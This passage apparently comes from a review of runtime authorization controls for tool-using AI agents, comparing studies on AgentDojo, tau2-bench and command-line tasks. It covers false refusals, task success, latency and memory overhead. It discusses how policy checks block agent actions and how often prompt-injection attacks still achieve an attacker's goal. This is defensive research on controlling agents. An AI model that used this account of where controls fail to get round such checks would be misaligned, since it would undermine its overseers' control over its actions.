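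Liu then applied three looser rules to the 241 writes. All three accepted different formats for the same date. The second also accepted equivalent names for a city, and the third instead ignored capitalisation and surrounding spaces in fields that identify people or objects. None of the rules changed any decision, so the refused dates were not just the reference dates written in another format that the rules recognised.

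As an extreme comparison, Liu also approved every call. This changed at least one decision in 110 of the 655 recorded sessions. In all 110, the first call with a changed decision altered the environment, and in four it achieved an attacker's goal.

Mild relaxation of the rules changed no decisions, so it did not let those four attacks through, though the paper's abstract can be read to mean that it did.

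Ignoring capital letters can allow a different recipient, so the absence of changes doesn't show that the tolerant rules are safe. Liu also designed or adjusted the rules after looking at the recorded data, and describes the analysis as exploratory. It covers only these recordings, and another set of tasks might contain many harmless differences in format.

### When a different write is not a wrong one

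Liu concludes that almost all the refusals reflect real departures from the reference actions, based on the 219 writes that differed in substance. The task may have other legitimate solutions, so these departures don't prove that the runtime was right to refuse the writes.

The follow-up's own results contradict this assumption. Under direct execution, GLM-5.3-flash made six writes outside the grant in its clean sessions. All six ran, although both controllers would have refused them. The model still passed AgentDojo's check on all 24 tasks, including those that contained these writes, with no sessions excluded.

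This doesn't show that the 219 refused writes were legitimate. AgentDojo's check might overlook an unwanted extra calendar event, and many of the refusals came from sessions that contained attack text. The 219 are writes that differ from one reference solution. The false rejection rate will remain unknown until people judge each write against the user's request without seeing that solution.

#### Other ways to complete a task

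Coding tasks provide a larger test of the same assumption. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy limited network access to a list of approved sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Before interpreting the agents' results, they examined whether each task was still possible:

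- On 50 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked.
- On 32, the reference solution failed, but the researchers wrote another that complied with the policy.
- The remaining seven required a forbidden action, so no compliant solution existed.

A tester who relied on the reference solutions alone would have declared 39 tasks impossible, when only seven were. Failures on those seven are due to the policy, which rules them out for any agent, but a failure on one of the other 82 may reflect how well the agent adapts.

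The strictest policy reduced average success on the 82 possible tasks from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Most of the loss came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its earlier level. Success on the other 50 hardly changed. An operator can therefore predict which tasks a proposed policy will make harder by running known solutions under it. Agents spent more time on workarounds, and more of their runs ended in timeouts or wrong answers, but they rarely gave up early.

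Some of the apparent losses came from the scoring. In one task, all 36 attempts under the strict policy failed because the check didn't cover the workspace where agents had built the required tool. When Davidovich and colleagues added that workspace to the check, 80.6 per cent of the attempts passed. Their study measures what agents lose under the restrictions, but not how many attacks the restrictions prevent.

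### Precise rules and lost work

Whether a stricter policy refuses more legitimate work depends on what it restricts. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that, like Conseca, generates a policy for each request. Its policies can also refer to the results of earlier calls. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy can require the recipient and amount to match the transaction history while leaving other fields, such as a search query, unrestricted.

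Across four models, agents with such a policy completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without one. Many failures came from wrong guesses about the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the database contained "London Luxury". Other policies rejected a legitimate change because they matched the request too literally, or left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

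Tiffany and colleagues also tested a simpler policy that allowed or denied each tool for the whole task. It reduced the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by at most two, but it did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Agents with Sapien policies completed 43 of 80 Toolathlon runs, compared with 45 without any policy. The simpler policy has to allow all email or none. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to carry out a to-do list it received by email. The simpler policy denied the email tool, so the agent could not send a required reply. Sapien allowed email only after the agent had read the to-do list, and only to the list's sender.

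In this case, the precise policies were both safer and more useful than the cruder tool lists. On Toolathlon, if we assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, the precise policies ruled out 64.6 per cent of attacks, compared with 32.4 per cent for the tool lists.

### Checks that raise task success

Checks before execution can also help an agent complete more tasks, as FORGE's policies did. Another experiment on the 50 airline tasks of tau2-bench tested four small programs that check each proposed change against the company's policy and the current database, and can block it. The programs only read data and use no language model. Without them, the airline's tools would execute any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the policy forbids.

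With GPT-4o mini, the average success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a separate set of 15 repetitions gave almost the same gain. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a check refused something, and did not clearly change on the other 24. The share of tasks that the agent completed in five out of five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but that test had only five repetitions and no second set. Both models are now old, so current ones may make fewer of these errors.

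The opposite result in Liu's follow-up has a plausible explanation. On the airline tasks, a forbidden change makes the task fail, so a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake. The reference-derived grants refused many writes that would not have made an AgentDojo task fail, so refusing them could only make success harder. The effect on task success depends on how many refused calls were errors and whether the agent recovers.

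The checks varied widely in accuracy. When the researchers compared refusals with the correct sequence of actions, a check on cancellations was right in all 161 cases, while one on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of 42. A correct refusal didn't guarantee that the agent would complete the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted alternative.

The gain also depends on what the tools already enforce. On eight retail tasks whose tools had their own policy checks, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a programming error that blocked corrected requests. The researchers wrote the airline checks from the policy but tested them on the tasks they had used during development, so the benefit might be smaller on new tasks. The refusals also came with explanations, which may account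 for part of the gain.

### Time

Liu measured the time that the controls themselves add by running the same scripted work through each configuration, with the same MCP server, inputs and responses. One workflow copied a file with one read and one write. Each configuration ran it 1,000 times after a warm-up in each of two passes.

| Configuration | Median time per copy, two passes | Added time |
|---|---|---|
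| Direct execution | 2.28 and 2.28 ms | |
| Gateway comparator | 2.38 and 2.30 ms | 0.10 and 0.03 ms |
| HCP | 2.54 and 2.59 ms | 0.26 and 0.31 ms |

HCP does more work because it creates two task records for each copy, along with policy decisions and audit entries. It adds about 11 to 14 per cent to a very short operation. When the workflow instead sent data over HTTP, which took about 33 milliseconds, the differences between configurations were no larger than the variation between passes.

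These delays are small compared with the time a model takes to respond. In the first live study, GPT took a median of 4.6 seconds per request, so one extra request after a refusal takes about 15,000 times as long as the delay HCP adds to a file copy. The scripted measurement excludes these retries and the time users spend reading approval dialogs.

Controls that consult a language model are much slower than rule-based ones. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to decide on critical requests from programs to the operating system. On software repair tasks without an attack, it made an average of 7.8 such decisions per task. They added 79 per cent to the running time and 38 per cent to the cost, while a rule-based alternative added very little time.

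A system can limit this delay by checking the calls it expects with ordinary code. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that approves calls without using a model if they match a prepared plan, and sends only the rest for review. Across 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time was 6.3 seconds with no defence and 10.3 seconds with ToolFence. CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds because it calls a model repeatedly for each task.

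### Memory

The overhead of HCP's design is clearer in memory use. After 1,000 file copies, HCP's memory use had grown by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for both the comparator and direct execution. HCP still held all 2,000 task records and 10,003 audit entries. When it also stored data behind handles, for pipes or sealed reads, its memory use grew by 10.1 MB, compared with 1.3 MB for the comparator with the same handle features.

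The additional 7 MB is about 7 kB per copy, which is modest for a record of what happened. But HCP never removes these records, so a million copies would need about 7.7 GB if growth continued at the same rate. The comparator makes the same decisions while keeping less in memory. HCP uses the extra memory to store a detailed history of tasks and decisions, not to check authorization.

A deployment would have to export old records or delete them after a set period, and Liu implemented neither. Deleting them too soon would remove evidence that an investigator might need. The timings exclude writing records to permanent storage, protecting them against alteration and sharing used approvals between machines. All the measurements ran on one shared computer with at most 16 workflows at a time, so they are weak evidence of how a large service would perform. They also exclude the work of writing grants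 and keeping them current. The live studies avoided this work by taking grants from solutions, which a real deployment would not have.
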